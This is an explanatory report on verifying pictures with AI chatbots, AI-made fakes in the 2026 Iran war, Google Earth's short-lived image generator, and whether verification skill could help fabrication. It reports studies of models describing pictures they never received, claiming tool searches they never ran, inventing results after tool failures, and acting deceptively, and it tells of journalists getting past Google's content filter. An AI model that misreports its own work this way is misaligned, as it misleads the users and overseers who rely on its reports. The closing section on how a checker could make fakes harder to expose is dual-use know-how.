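Some answers are not based on the picture at all. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about pictures without attaching any. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two Claude 4.5 models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind testers often use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The invented details included license plates and locations. So if an upload fails, the user may get a full report on a picture the model never received.

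An investigator can check whether a model's answer relies on the picture by putting the same question and caption to it in a new chat with no picture attached. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares answers with and without the picture in this way to label suspect ones. The question should not mention that the picture is missing, because Asadi and colleagues found that models did markedly worse when told to guess. If the model describes much the same scene, the caption probably supplied it. It also helps to ask about the picture without its caption, so that the model has only the picture to draw on.

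### Whether the model had the tool

When an answer mentions a map or an image search, the investigator needs to know whether the model had access to one. The Street View comparison for the Copenhagen street was apparently invented. In the test by Di Gisi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro also reported checking a park in Milan against outside resources. The prompt may have encouraged this by telling the model to alternate between "Thought" and "Action". Developers use that format for models with real tools, but here an action meant only stating an inference. The model was no more accurate with these supposed checks than with the plainest prompt.

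Talreja and colleagues saw this often enough to name it "False Tool Use". In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed a scene in Ukraine, partly from blurry letters on a bus stop, and added that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact spot. The model had no access to Google Maps, so getting the country right is not evidence that it ran the search.

Models that have tools can also report results without using them. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, examined 13 older models with simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools. Depending on the model, this happened in 0% to 42.5% of runs. Much of it was due to the test software, which ended a run if the model requested a tool and gave its final answer in the same reply, so the rates are a poor guide to commercial chatbots. But people reading the answers did not reliably notice the problem. In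 a sample of 100 runs, at least two of the three human reviewers accepted each of eight answers that rested on no tool call. The reviewers saw only a description of each task, not the correct values, which put them in roughly the same position as someone reading a chatbot's report on an unfamiliar picture.

A tool may also run and return nothing useful. Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, made models call tools that were certain to fail. In 14.10% of responses, the model either gave a value that the tool had not supplied or declined with a made-up excuse. Adding one instruction that required the model to state "OK" or "FAILED" before answering lowered this rate to 0.87%. The tests involved internal business systems, so the effect on image searches is unknown, but an investigator can easily ask the model to report the outcome of each search before it draws any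 conclusion.

Even a record of a tool call does not prove that the tool performed the task. OpenAI found deceptive behaviours in GPT-5.1 Thinking, including one it calls "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The investigator has to check the tool's input and output.

This is especially awkward when the tool is available only through a chatbot. In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary had posted a version of the same scene in which she was composed. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes how its reporters asked Gemini to check the White House picture for Google's SynthID watermark. Gemini's first answer was that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI, and The Intercept published a story. When the reporters asked again,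 the answer was that the picture was authentic, with no mention of SynthID. The third answer was that SynthID showed the picture was not made with Google AI.

Google could not reproduce the first result. The reporters had no other way to run the detector, so they could not tell whether the first answer was a false positive or the third had missed a real watermark. The earlier, composed photograph was much better evidence that somebody had altered the picture. For the same reason, it is worth asking a chatbot for things the investigator can open, such as the page where it found an earlier copy or the coordinates of a Street View match. If the chatbot reports a successful search but can't supply a page showing the picture, the investigator should run the search again.

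### What a flagged picture proves

Suppose that a detector did run and called a picture fake. How likely the picture is to be fake depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate. Bayes' theorem combines them:

chance that a flagged picture is fake = b·h / (b·h + (1 − b)·f)

Here b is the base rate, h is the hit rate and f is the false positive rate. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real pictures. If it checks 1,000 pictures, of which 200 (20%) are fake, it flags 180 of the fakes and 80 of the 800 real pictures. Of the 260 flagged pictures, 180 (69%) are fake.

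If only 20 of the 1,000 pictures (2%) are fake, the detector flags 18 fakes and 98 real pictures, so a flagged picture has only a 16% chance of being fake. The chance is lower because the same detector now has far more real pictures to get wrong.

The table compares this imaginary detector with one that has the error rates of Gemini 3.8 Flash in the test by Yu and colleagues:

| Hit rate and false positive rate | Base rate | Flagged picture is fake | Unflagged picture is fake |
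|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 20% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 90% and 10% | 2% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 60% and 1.6% | 20% | 90% | 9.2% |
| 60% and 1.6% | 2% | 43% | 0.8% |

The second detector misses far more fakes, but the pictures it flags are more likely to be fake. When fakes are rare, the false positive rate matters most. At a base rate of 2%, raising the first detector's hit rate from 90% to 100% would increase the chance that a flagged picture is fake only from 16% to 17%. Cutting its false positive rate from 10% to 1% would increase that chance to 65%.

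Most photographs that politicians post of themselves at events are probably real, so false alarms can easily make up a large share of a detector's flags. Full Fact (2026) reported in October that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

An investigator can estimate the base rate, the share of pictures that are AI-generated, from past work. If 10 of the last 100 pictures from a similar source turned out to be AI-generated, 10% is a reasonable start. The source has to be similar because pictures that readers send to a fact-checker as suspicious will include a higher share of fakes than a news agency's archive. Recycled pictures do not belong in this estimate, since a detector of AI images is not designed to find them. If the base rate is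 very uncertain, it makes sense to run the calculation with both a low and a high value. If the two results support different verdicts, the detector's output is not enough to choose between them.

### When several checks amount to one

A second detector adds a lot if its errors are unrelated to the first's. A base rate of 2% means the odds that a picture is fake are 1 to 49. A flag multiplies those odds by h/f, which is 9 for the detector that flags 90% of fakes and 10% of real pictures. The odds become 9 to 49, or a 16% chance that the picture is fake. A flag from an equally good, independent detector multiplies the odds by 9 again, to 81 to 49, or 62%.

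If the second detector is a copy of the first, its flag adds no information, and the chance that the picture is fake stays at 16%. Most real cases fall between copying and full independence. Suppose both detectors react to heavy compression, so the second wrongly flags half of the real pictures that the first wrongly flagged, but still catches 90% of the fakes the first caught. Its flag then multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and the chance rises from 16% to about 25%. The second detector's error rate on pictures the first got wrong is the important figure, but published accuracy figures rarely include it.

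Several checks by the same model are even less independent, because one misreading can affect them all. Once Grok had settled on Venice, any search for the date or the photographer would have been about the wrong flood. Gurram measured this effect by changing one detail in an agent's first tool request, such as replacing London with Manchester, and the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. A weather service given the wrong city returns accurate weather for that city, which can look like a second piece of evidence.

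Asking a different company's chatbot is a limited check, because different chatbots can make the same mistake. In the NewsGuard test by Chomnalez and Marchl, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all accepted as real a fake Sora video of an airline employee removing a passenger for wearing a "Make America Great Again" hat. Full Fact lists 33 errors from before it published its own articles, and more than one model was wrong in 17 of them. In one case, ChatGPT and all three Gemini models mistook a march from September 2025 for one in May 2026. The list leaves out the claims that every model got right, so it can't be used to measure exactly how closely the models' errors are related. But the shared errors are enough to show that matching answers from four models shouldn't be counted as four independent confirmations.

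Some of this agreement may come from the models drawing on the same web pages. After Full Fact published its articles, several models gave corrected answers that cited those articles. This helps the public, but an investigator who counts both the article and the chatbot's answer is counting one source twice.

Better corroboration comes from evidence with a different origin, such as a shadow measured by hand, a satellite image from another supplier or a second witness's video. Such evidence is becoming scarcer in some wars. Alison Killing, a visual investigator at the Financial Times, told Columbia Journalism Review that far less open-source footage has come out of Iran and Gaza than came out of Syria and Ukraine, according to *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

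In the same interviews, the verification expert Henk van Ess described pictures that are genuine apart from one altered detail, such as a badge on a soldier's uniform. He argued that an investigator who relies only on detectors or only on traditional detective work will probably fail. The two methods can fail for different reasons, which is a good argument for using both.

The results should not simply be counted against each other, because one genuine earlier copy outweighs any number of checks that found nothing wrong. It is usually best to give separate verdicts on the place, date, event and file, and to say which remain unproven. Each verdict should be dated and list its evidence, because new material may change it. The Associated Press amended its investigation of the Al-Ahli hospital explosion after more videos emerged, although it said its broader assessment had not changed.

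### Dividing the work

The model is most useful at the start, when a wrong suggestion wastes only a few minutes. It can list clues, translate signs, read blurred lettering and propose places to look. Most of the models in the Tow Center's test could read out-of-focus text in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest, which led them to the exact location. This help is most valuable when a picture has never been online before, because reverse image search cannot find a match.

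The investigator should do the reverse image search, compare the scene with a map, measure the shadows and contact the photographer. Mike Caulfield, who researches online information, told Columbia Journalism Review that a model's reasoning is "very often just a first draft", and that its value lies in giving the user something to verify.

Paying for a more powerful mode does not change this division. The Tow Center found that "Deep Research" and "Extended Thinking" modes produced more answers but not necessarily more correct ones. GIJN reports that in Bellingcat's test, the €200-a-month GPT-5 Pro did no better than o4-mini-high on five of the hardest photographs. Both results concern 2025 products, but a longer and more confident report gives the reader more to check.

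There seems to be no published trial testing whether people who work this way reach better verdicts on pictures than people who work alone. The available figures cover people without help, and they leave plenty of room for a tool to help. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports that U.S. adults recognised AI images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but those from models released since 2025 only 54%.

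Working with a model may help investigators. Tan and colleagues found that people and models tended to make different mistakes, so each could catch some of the other's. Talreja and colleagues suggest that people and machines may be best at geolocation when they work together, as researchers have found for face recognition. But a model's fluent, wrong explanation could persuade an investigator to abandon a correct judgement. A proper trial would assign people at random to work with or without a model, include real pictures as well as fakes, and report results separately for cases where the model was wrong.

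### When the public asks a chatbot

Many people ask a chatbot directly, for instance by tagging Grok under a post on X, and get an answer that no investigator has checked. Full Fact found that Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro both described a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake, describing genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and repeated it after Full Fact had published the correct explanation.

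The wrong answers can sound well researched. Chomnalez and Marchl showed chatbots a Sora video of an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old. ChatGPT and Gemini answered that news sources confirmed the event or were consistent with it. Grok mistook the Sora logo on another video for the name of a broadcaster, "Sora News". The chatbots rarely warned that they could not detect AI-generated content. Gemini did so in 10% of the tests, Grok in 13%, and ChatGPT even less often. In an earlier case that AFP (2025) investigated, Gemini and Copilot both said a Gemini-generated picture of a protest was genuine.

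Chatbots do much better with written news. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports a two-week test in February 2026 with 150 new multiple-choice questions a day, all based on that day's BBC reporting. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly and Grok 4 answered 95.0%. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test of 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots handled them surprisingly well, but some AI summaries in search engines warranted more caution.

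These results do not carry over easily to pictures. A chatbot can often find articles that contradict a false story that has spread in text, but a new picture may have no articles about it yet. The Stanford test also found that accuracy dropped sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise. Someone who asks "Is this the fire in Tel Aviv?" about a video from Glasgow has included such a premise. It is safer to ask "Where might this be?", which doesn't suggest an answer.

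Caulfield worries that people without expertise can't tell when a model is right and when it is making things up. Opening the links the model gives can still help them. Tuquero (2026), in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, quotes open-source analyst Tal Hagin's advice to check a chatbot's sources and never rely on its summary alone. If the linked page does not show the picture or mention the event, the answer has no support.

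### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also help people deny real evidence. Someone filmed committing a crime can say that AI made the video, and the claim is plausible because AI could have. This advantage is called the liar's dividend. Liars can benefit from it without making a fake themselves, as long as their audience knows that fakes are common.

Some people dismissed real pictures from the Iran war as AI-generated. Tuquero describes an account on X that accused the New York Times of publishing an AI-generated picture of huge crowds in Tehran after Iran named a new supreme leader. A photojournalist had taken the picture. The photograph of the graves in Minab drew similar accusations. Both cases show how easily an accusation can spread before anyone has checked it. Neither shows a guilty party escaping blame, because the accusers were not responsible for what the pictures showed.

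Unreliable checking tools make it easier to dismiss real photographs as fake. If someone runs a real photograph through ten independent detectors, each with a false positive rate of 10%, the chance that at least one labels it fake is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The true figure would be lower because real detectors share some of their errors, but a person who wants a "fake" verdict can keep trying and publish only the result that suits them. Chatbots can be misused the same way, since each model in the Tow Center's test labeled at least one of ten real photographs AI-generated.

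An accusation of fakery needs the same scrutiny as the picture. The accuser should be able to say which tool produced the verdict, which file they submitted and what other tools found. A single screenshot of a chatbot's answer is almost worthless as evidence. The best reply to a false accusation is evidence that does not depend on how the picture looks, such as the photographer's original file, a valid camera credential or footage of the same scene that someone else shot from a different position.

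A denial can still succeed when no such evidence exists, for example because the only witness is in hiding or the only copy came through a private chat. An investigator may then have to report finding neither signs of fabrication nor proof of authenticity. A denial from someone with an obvious motive to lie is little reason to strengthen that verdict. It is weak evidence about the file, since a guilty person would probably deny a real picture and a fake one alike.

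## How AI-made fakes were used and exposed in 2026

The war that began on 28 February 2026, when U.S. and Israeli forces attacked Iran, probably gave investigators more AI-made pictures to check than any earlier conflict. On 4 March, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify wrote that the war might already have broken the record for viral AI fakes, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*. The New York Times identified more than 110 fake pictures and videos from the first two weeks, which together reached millions of people, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*.

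Many of the fakes exaggerated Iran's success. After Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have attacked the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, AI-generated pictures of the ship in flames spread widely, although the U.S. said the attack had failed. The analytics firm Cyabra found that most of the AI fakes served pro-Iranian propaganda. Iran released AI-generated imagery through state-affiliated channels (Tuquero, 2026), but a picture's pro-Iranian message does not prove that the government made it.

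The New York Times also noticed that people usually filmed real strikes from a distance and at night, while the fakes looked like action films, with mushroom clouds and glowing missiles. This difference can help an investigator decide what to check first, but a fake that resembled a shaky night video would have been less likely to end up in the count.

### The radar in Qatar

Chopra reports in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* that the Tehran Times, a state-aligned English-language daily, posted false before-and-after images of an American radar in Qatar and claimed the equipment was "completely destroyed". Other users said the site was Al Udeid, a U.S. air base outside Doha.

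The "before" picture was a Google Earth image of a U.S. naval base in Bahrain, and someone made the "after" picture by using AI to add damage to it. The newspaper's post drew more than 950,000 views, according to DW. Chopra reports that the manipulated picture reached millions as it spread in several languages.

In *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, Summers (2026) noted that the "after" picture of a base showed buildings at the top and bottom that were missing from the "before" picture. Google's detector found a SynthID watermark, which meant that Google's AI had generated "all or part" of the picture. The watermark could not identify the base, so that required matching the "before" picture with Google's own map.

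By the time AAP published its findings on 3 March, BBC Verify and the fact-checking site Misbar had also debunked the images. The war had begun on 28 February, so exposing them took at most three days. The images were still prominent enough on 29 March for DW to debunk them again.

Much of the claim was nearly true, so a reader who learned only that the pictures were false could have wrongly concluded that Iran had hit neither base. Al Jazeera reported on 1 March that two ballistic missiles had struck Al Udeid. Genuine satellite images that Reuters published showed damage to the base in Bahrain, including the white dome visible in the fake.

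### The painted aircraft

Another supposed satellite image was AI-generated. It made the attackers look foolish by appearing to show that U.S. and Israeli jets had attacked a decoy. Iran had supposedly painted the outline of a plane on the ground and kept its real aircraft elsewhere. The image spread on Instagram, Threads and X, though Chopra gives no view count.

Open-source analyst Tal Hagin flagged the picture, partly because the coordinates printed on it were gibberish. AFP then found a SynthID watermark. Coordinates are one of the quickest details to check. A latitude can't exceed 90° or a longitude 180°, and anyone can look up a valid pair on a map to see whether it matches an airfield. Correct coordinates would have proved very little, since a faker can copy them from a map.

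It is unclear how long the picture circulated before Hagin and AFP exposed it. Their checks showed that the picture was fabricated, but not whether Iran had used painted decoys somewhere else. An investigator could not have settled that with a satellite image of the site, because there was no real location to examine.

### A fake schoolbag from a real attack

Iran's embassy in Austria posted a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag after the strike on the school in Minab. A fact-checker at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE reported that Google's detector had found a SynthID watermark, which meant Google's AI had made the picture. The EBU's article on the case appeared about five days into the war, so the fake was exposed within about five days of being posted. The article gives no figure for how many people saw the post.

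The picture added no evidence of the attack, which was already well documented. Journalists had geolocated the school using satellite images and eyewitness videos, relying partly on Farsi signs on two nearby Revolutionary Guard buildings. A fabricated picture can weaken a true account like this one, because people who want to deny the deaths can point to it.

Some people were already calling genuine evidence fake. Social media users accused RTVE and other outlets of publishing a false picture of the destruction in Minab, and some asked Grok to check it. Grok wrongly answered that the picture was old, kept giving that answer for hours and called the news reports a hoax. Users had linked the picture to a 2021 attack in Kabul, but it was a real picture of Minab.

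Official accounts on the other side also posted AI-made material. In a 72-second video on Benjamin Netanyahu's account, the Israeli prime minister seemed to address Iranians in Farsi, a language he does not speak. RTVE found that the footage was real but the voice was AI-generated. A government account is good evidence of what the government wants people to see, but its images and videos need the same checks as anyone else's.

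### Accounts that pose as investigators

Several fakes reached the public through imposter OSINT accounts, which copy the look of real investigators. The best-documented one posed as the Chinese company MizarVision. The account, created in January, gave its location as "Chinatown, Portland" and put the company's mark on pictures such as a fake image of burning oil tanks in Qatar. It is no longer online.

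Accounts posing as open-source intelligence (OSINT) investigators were active before AI-made satellite images became common. Al-Monitor's *Digital sleuths fuel misinformation after Iran strikes* (2024) describes how some of them presented a months-old video of lights in the night sky as Iranian drones over Israel during Iran's attack in April 2024. Such accounts can now use image generators to make what looks like original satellite evidence.

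The disguise works partly because outsiders depend on real OSINT accounts during a war. Hagin told AFP that investigators had used public satellite images to get around censorship in countries such as Iran, and that "disinformation agents" were now exploiting this. He told PolitiFact (2026) that some accounts change identity to suit the latest crisis. An account's age is therefore a poor guide, but its older posts can show what it used to be. Another good test is whether an account names the satellite, date and exact place, so that others can repeat the work.

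### Pictures from photo agencies

Newsrooms usually trust licensed agencies to know who took a picture, and in March this led several German news outlets to publish pictures that were very likely AI-generated. The pictures came from the agency SalamPix and reached German image databases through the French agency Abaca Press. Der Spiegel removed several of them from its coverage of Iran. The Decoder lists Die Zeit, Süddeutsche Zeitung, Stern and the broadcaster WDR among the other outlets affected. Indicator's *The Instagram AI influencer grift is evolving* reports that outlets in the Netherlands also published pictures from the agency that Der Spiegel had identified.

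DW's discovery of the invented car and bus shows that careful inspection could have stopped some of these pictures. But an editor on deadline has little reason to check a licensed picture for such details when two agencies have already handled it. Each agency's name makes the picture look more reliable, even if neither has established who made it.

An Iranian photographer admitted feeding pictures from a Revolutionary Guards platform into the same supply chain without labelling them. Readers would need to know who supplied the pictures even if all of them were genuine, because an unaltered photograph from one side's armed forces can pass a watermark check, a detector and a shadow measurement. An agency credit identifies the seller, so an editor may still need to ask the agency for the photographer's name and the original file.

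### Fewer satellite images to check against

Satellite companies can convincingly expose a fake when they have their own images of the place. During a militant attack on the airport in Niamey, the capital of Niger, pictures circulated that seemed to show the main civilian terminal on fire. The satellite company Vantor told AFP that its imagery had helped confirm the pictures were fake. Such imagery is better evidence than a watermark, which can show where a picture came from but not what happened to the terminal.

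During the Iran war, the public had less access to satellite images. Planet Labs, which runs the world's largest fleet of Earth observation satellites, extended the delay on releasing its sharp images of the region from four days to two weeks. The restriction covered all of Iran, the Gulf states and allied military bases. Vantor blocked images of U.S. and allied bases.

A fake image of a destroyed base, posted on the day of an attack, could spread for two weeks before Planet's image appeared. AAP could expose the radar picture much sooner because it needed only an old reference image and a watermark. But finding out how badly Iran had damaged the real bases required new images, which had become scarce.

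Despite the restrictions, Vantor released images from 2 March that showed damage at Iran's Natanz nuclear site, an Iranian airbase and a Saudi oil refinery. But the restrictions apply especially to U.S. and allied bases, which makes claims about damage to that side harder to check. Critics argued that this could shape public accounts of the war and hide the effects of attacks on U.S. bases.

Accounts differ on who was behind the restrictions. Planet and Vantor told the Washington Post that they were not acting on government orders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) states that Planet blocked its images of the Middle East in direct response to a request from the Trump administration. Both could be true, because a company can agree to a request without being ordered to, and the restrictions changed over time.

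### The Google Earth image generator

The person who faked the radar picture had combined a Google Earth image with Google's AI. On 30 July 2026, Google put both in one product. Horowitz (2026) announced in *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* that users of the web version could choose a real place and have Google's image generator, Nano Banana 2, redraw it to match a written request.

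Horowitz, the product manager, suggested five kinds of use. Teachers could show a class what Pompeii looked like before the eruption, and students could make an infographic about a landmark. Architects could present a new shopping district on an empty lot, a family could picture a lakeside cabin before building it, and anyone could turn a favourite place into science fiction. Google's help page *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)* adds smaller planning examples, such as a park, bike lanes or a solar farm. These uses are reasonable because many people find a picture easier to judge than a site plan.

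The help page also describes safeguards. Every image was supposed to carry visible and invisible watermarks, and users could save images only inside their Google Earth projects, but people shared screenshots anyway. Hong (2026), in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*, gives a conflicting account of the visible watermark, reporting that the images carried only digital watermarks and did not immediately look AI-generated.

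Google also said it blocked images on harmful topics, but journalists and researchers got past this limit within hours. They produced convincing images of bomb damage, fires, floods, missile bases, nuclear plants and groups of refugees in real places where none of these things existed. Henk van Ess, the verification expert who first raised the alarm, said the tool had refused none of his requests, according to NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). NPR's own test showed Iran's Kharg Island on fire. AFP and BBC Verify got similar results, and BBC Verify's images included Russian tanks in Kyiv, according to The Next Web's *Google pulls its Earth AI image tool one day after launch*.

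Most of these were tests by people who openly said so. GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that verifies pictures from conflicts, reported that other users were already adding military positions and relabelling buildings as schools. None of these reports identifies a picture from the tool that deceived a large audience during the day the tool was available.

Critics objected especially to where Google had put the generator. Investigators use Google's maps and satellite images as a reference. Pixel Envy's *How to Plant a Nuclear Plant in Iran* quotes a post in which van Ess stressed that this works because every image has a date. In the radar case, for example, DW could trace the "before" picture to a known day in 2025. Van Ess complained that Google had now "added a button that makes things up", according to The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after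 backlash* (2026).

Google replied that the generated images never appeared in the main Google Earth view that other people see. This means the reference images stayed intact, and an investigator could still compare a suspicious screenshot with the real map. The radar fake shows that people could make such pictures months before the feature existed. Jake Godin, a senior researcher at Bellingcat, accepted that such fakes had already appeared but argued that the tool would multiply them by "streamlining the process".

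The other main worry was that officials could use the liar's dividend to dismiss genuine satellite images as fake. Such images used to be hard to imitate because they came from a few companies and institutions with cameras in orbit. One well-known OSINT account described the damage to their credibility as "immediate, catastrophic", according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026). Such damage is plausible, but its size is unknown because nobody seems to have measured trust in satellite images before and after Google launched the editor.

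The Federation of American Scientists warned that a supplier of map images under a government's influence could use AI to make a new missile silo look like farmland, and investigators might never notice. Governments already have sensitive sites hidden on maps. In 2018 the federation found that the Russian service Yandex had blurred more than 300 military sites in Israel and Turkey. But blurring draws attention to a site, and investigators can often find a clear image on another service. The federation gives no example of AI being used to disguise a site this way, and the Google Earth feature could not have done it, because it left the shared map unchanged.

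Google first defended the feature by saying that anyone unsure about an image could ask Gemini or use Google's image search to check for a SynthID watermark. The federation answered that researchers had quickly disproved this, and that people who see a dramatic picture are unlikely to check it anyway. One of the false images of Qatar's oil fields supports the second objection, since it circulated in March with Gemini's visible mark still in the corner. Emily Black, a computer scientist at New York University, told Fortune that ordinary warnings often fail to stop people from following harmful AI advice. Her evidence comes from text chatbots, so it may not apply in the same way to pictures.

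On 31 July Google withdrew the feature. The company said geospatial professionals had used it for "a range of useful purposes", but people had also shared screenshots of images that appeared to violate its policies. It acknowledged that people "uniquely trust Google Earth for a reliable view of the world". Google said it was rolling the feature back while it worked on "stronger guardrails". Schenck (2026), in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation*, took this to mean the feature would return.

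There is no sign that the Google Earth feature has come back. Google did not immediately answer when Fortune asked in August whether it would. Google Earth's release notes up to 30 November 2026 list nothing like it, but they are not conclusive, since their 30 July entry doesn't mention the original launch either.

### How common AI-made fakes are

Full Fact's records give the best picture of the growth in AI fakes outside the war. The charity suspected AI involvement in four of the fact-checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026). Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that by October 2026, AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checked.

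The growth is real, but the figures do not form a single trend. Full Fact's *A system under strain* (2026) reports that the charity published more than 750 fact-checks and related pieces in 2025, or about 62 a month. The 27 from October 2025 would be about 43% of an average month's total, well above the later figure of nearly a quarter. This is most likely because "suspected involvement" is a broader category than AI-generated content, though October 2025 may also have been unusually busy. Fact-checkers also choose what to check, so neither figure measures the share of AI fakes among all the pictures people see.

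Many of these fakes probably do little harm. Full Fact and the University of Westminster assessed 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that circulated in the UK between January 2025 and March 2026, including videos, audio, images and false statements by chatbots. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* classed 94 of them (83.9%) as substantively misleading, but only 46 (41.1%) as having substantive potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest, financial loss or damage to health. The other 66 (58.9%) had very limited potential or none.

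These percentages describe only the sample, since Full Fact did not try to collect every AI fake in circulation. They also reflect judgements of what each item could do. Actual effects are harder to establish, but in 2023, for example, an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly unsettled financial markets.

Full Fact's annual report found that misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication. The early days of the Iran war fit this. AAP's fact-check from 3 March and EBU's article include these false claims:

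| Claim | What it really was | How fact-checkers knew |
|---|---|---|
| The CIA's headquarters in Dubai on fire | A 2015 fire at a residential building in Sharjah | News reports from 2015 showed the fire |
| The Burj Khalifa tower on fire | A picture from 2015 of the tower in fog | A reverse image search found the original |
| The funeral of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei | The funeral of the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah in February 2025 | The procession matched a news report from Beirut |
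| The aftermath of a drone attack on the U.S. embassy in Riyadh | An earlier car accident in Riyadh | EBU does not describe the check |
| Khamenei's body under rubble | An AI-generated picture | Google's detector found a SynthID watermark |

An AI detector could have flagged only the last picture. The other four were older images reused with false captions, so someone who starts by checking whether AI made them may correctly conclude that it didn't and still believe the captions.

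Some fake satellite images are made without AI. Brady Africk, who analyses satellite imagery at the American Enterprise Institute, told AFP that some of the false images seemed to have been edited by hand, often by pasting signs of damage onto a real picture. Russia faked satellite images after the downing of a Malaysian airliner in 2014, long before image generators were widely available.

### The fakes that nobody exposed

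Known fakes are the ones somebody caught, so they make fakes look easier to expose than they are. Google's watermark helped expose the radar picture, the painted aircraft, the schoolbag and the picture of Khamenei's body. Fakes from generators without a watermark are more likely to go undetected, so these cases don't show that most wartime fakes come from Google's tools.

The distortion can be large. Suppose 100 fakes are in circulation, half of them watermarked, and investigators expose 90% of the watermarked ones and 30% of the others. They would expose 45 watermarked fakes and 15 unmarked ones, so three-quarters of the known fakes would carry a watermark, although only half of all the fakes did.

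Average exposure times have the same problem. Investigators caught the radar fake within three days, but a fake that nobody has caught after nine months is not included in any average. Fact-checkers also concentrate on pictures that spread widely, so they are less likely to see one sent privately to a single investigator or submitted to an inspector, as the edited shopfront in China was.

Small alterations to real photographs are probably the most under-represented fakes among known cases. People can notice gibberish coordinates or a building that changes shape, but they may have no reason to check a picture with one object removed. Detectors usually missed such edits in the test by Yu and colleagues. The public is unlikely to catch what detectors miss, since only 3% of UK adults in a YouGov poll for Full Fact in March 2026 said they found it very easy to tell a real video from an AI-generated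 one.

To get a better estimate, investigators would have to take a random sample of pictures from a war, including ones nobody had questioned, and try to trace each to its photographer. Even then, some fakes would pass and many genuine pictures would remain unconfirmed.

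## Whether skill at verification makes a model better at fabrication

In 2026, investigators exposed some fakes by spotting crude errors, such as gibberish coordinates on a satellite image and buildings that changed shape between two pictures. A model that can find such errors in other people's pictures could, in principle, find them in its own. Improving a model's skill at verification might therefore also make its fakes harder to expose.

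Suppose two models use the same image generator, start from the same material and get the same number of attempts, but one is better at verification. If skill at verification makes a model better at fabrication, a larger share of the better verifier's fabrications will pass expert checks.

Holding the generator constant matters because newer models tend to be better at most things. More data and computing power may help a developer's model both make more convincing pictures and catch more fakes, even if neither skill contributes to the other. The choice of measure also matters, because most tests of image generators record how closely a picture follows the request or how much a batch of pictures resembles real photographs in general. A generator can do well on both and still produce a supposedly current street scene with a shop that closed last year.

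### How the skill could carry over

Verification and fabrication require some of the same knowledge, such as which road markings a country uses and when its trees lose their leaves. If a single model does both jobs, what it learns from one may help with the other.

A good checker could also criticise a generator's drafts, even if the two share nothing. A vision-language model lists what is wrong with a picture, and an image editor tries to fix those faults. Researchers already use this arrangement to make generators follow requests more closely.

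A model might also know how investigators work, and therefore which errors are most likely to give a fake away. This knowledge probably adds the least, because anyone can read investigators' published methods, such as First Draft's checklist or the Berkeley Protocol, without an AI model.

### What a better checker cannot supply

A model can learn a fact as text and still fail to draw it. In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained four models on facts about invented characters, such as each character's favourite fruit. The training changed only the part of each model that handles language. They then asked the models for pictures that depended on those facts, and the models got between 4% and 16% of the pictures right.

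Writing out the relevant fact before drawing raised the score of BAGEL, one of the four models, from 6% to 44%. In a separate set of arithmetic and symbol puzzles, where the model might have to draw as many erasers as "3 − 2", written reasoning raised its average from 3% to 51%. These were open models from 2025, and current products may do better. But even with written reasoning, BAGEL failed about half the time on tasks much simpler than drawing a street scene. Stating that a shadow should be two-thirds as long as a post is easier than drawing it at that length.

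A fake must also agree with records that its maker does not control. A checker could have made the flames in the fake pictures of Niamey's airport more convincing, but it could not have changed Vantor's satellite archive or what people at the airport saw and filmed.

This protection is weaker where few such records exist. Perhaps nobody photographed a private yard on the day in question, and during the Iran war satellite companies withheld or delayed many of their sharp images. Verification skill would therefore help a faker most when investigators have little evidence besides the picture.

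Using a checker would barely improve some fakes. A recycled photograph is already internally consistent. An edit that removes one object leaves the rest of a real scene unchanged, and most detectors already miss such edits.

### How small improvements add up

The arithmetic that makes a real picture hard to confirm also works against a faker, who has to get every detail right. Suppose an investigator checks ten independent details and rejects the picture if any of them is wrong. If each detail is right with probability p, then:

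chance that the fake passes = p¹⁰

If the chance of getting each detail right (p) is 0.90, the fake passes 35% of the time. If p is 0.95, it passes 60% of the time. Halving the error rate on each detail therefore raises the pass rate by 25 percentage points, so a checker would not have to be brilliant to help. This is the best reason to take seriously the claim that skill at verification makes a model better at fabrication.

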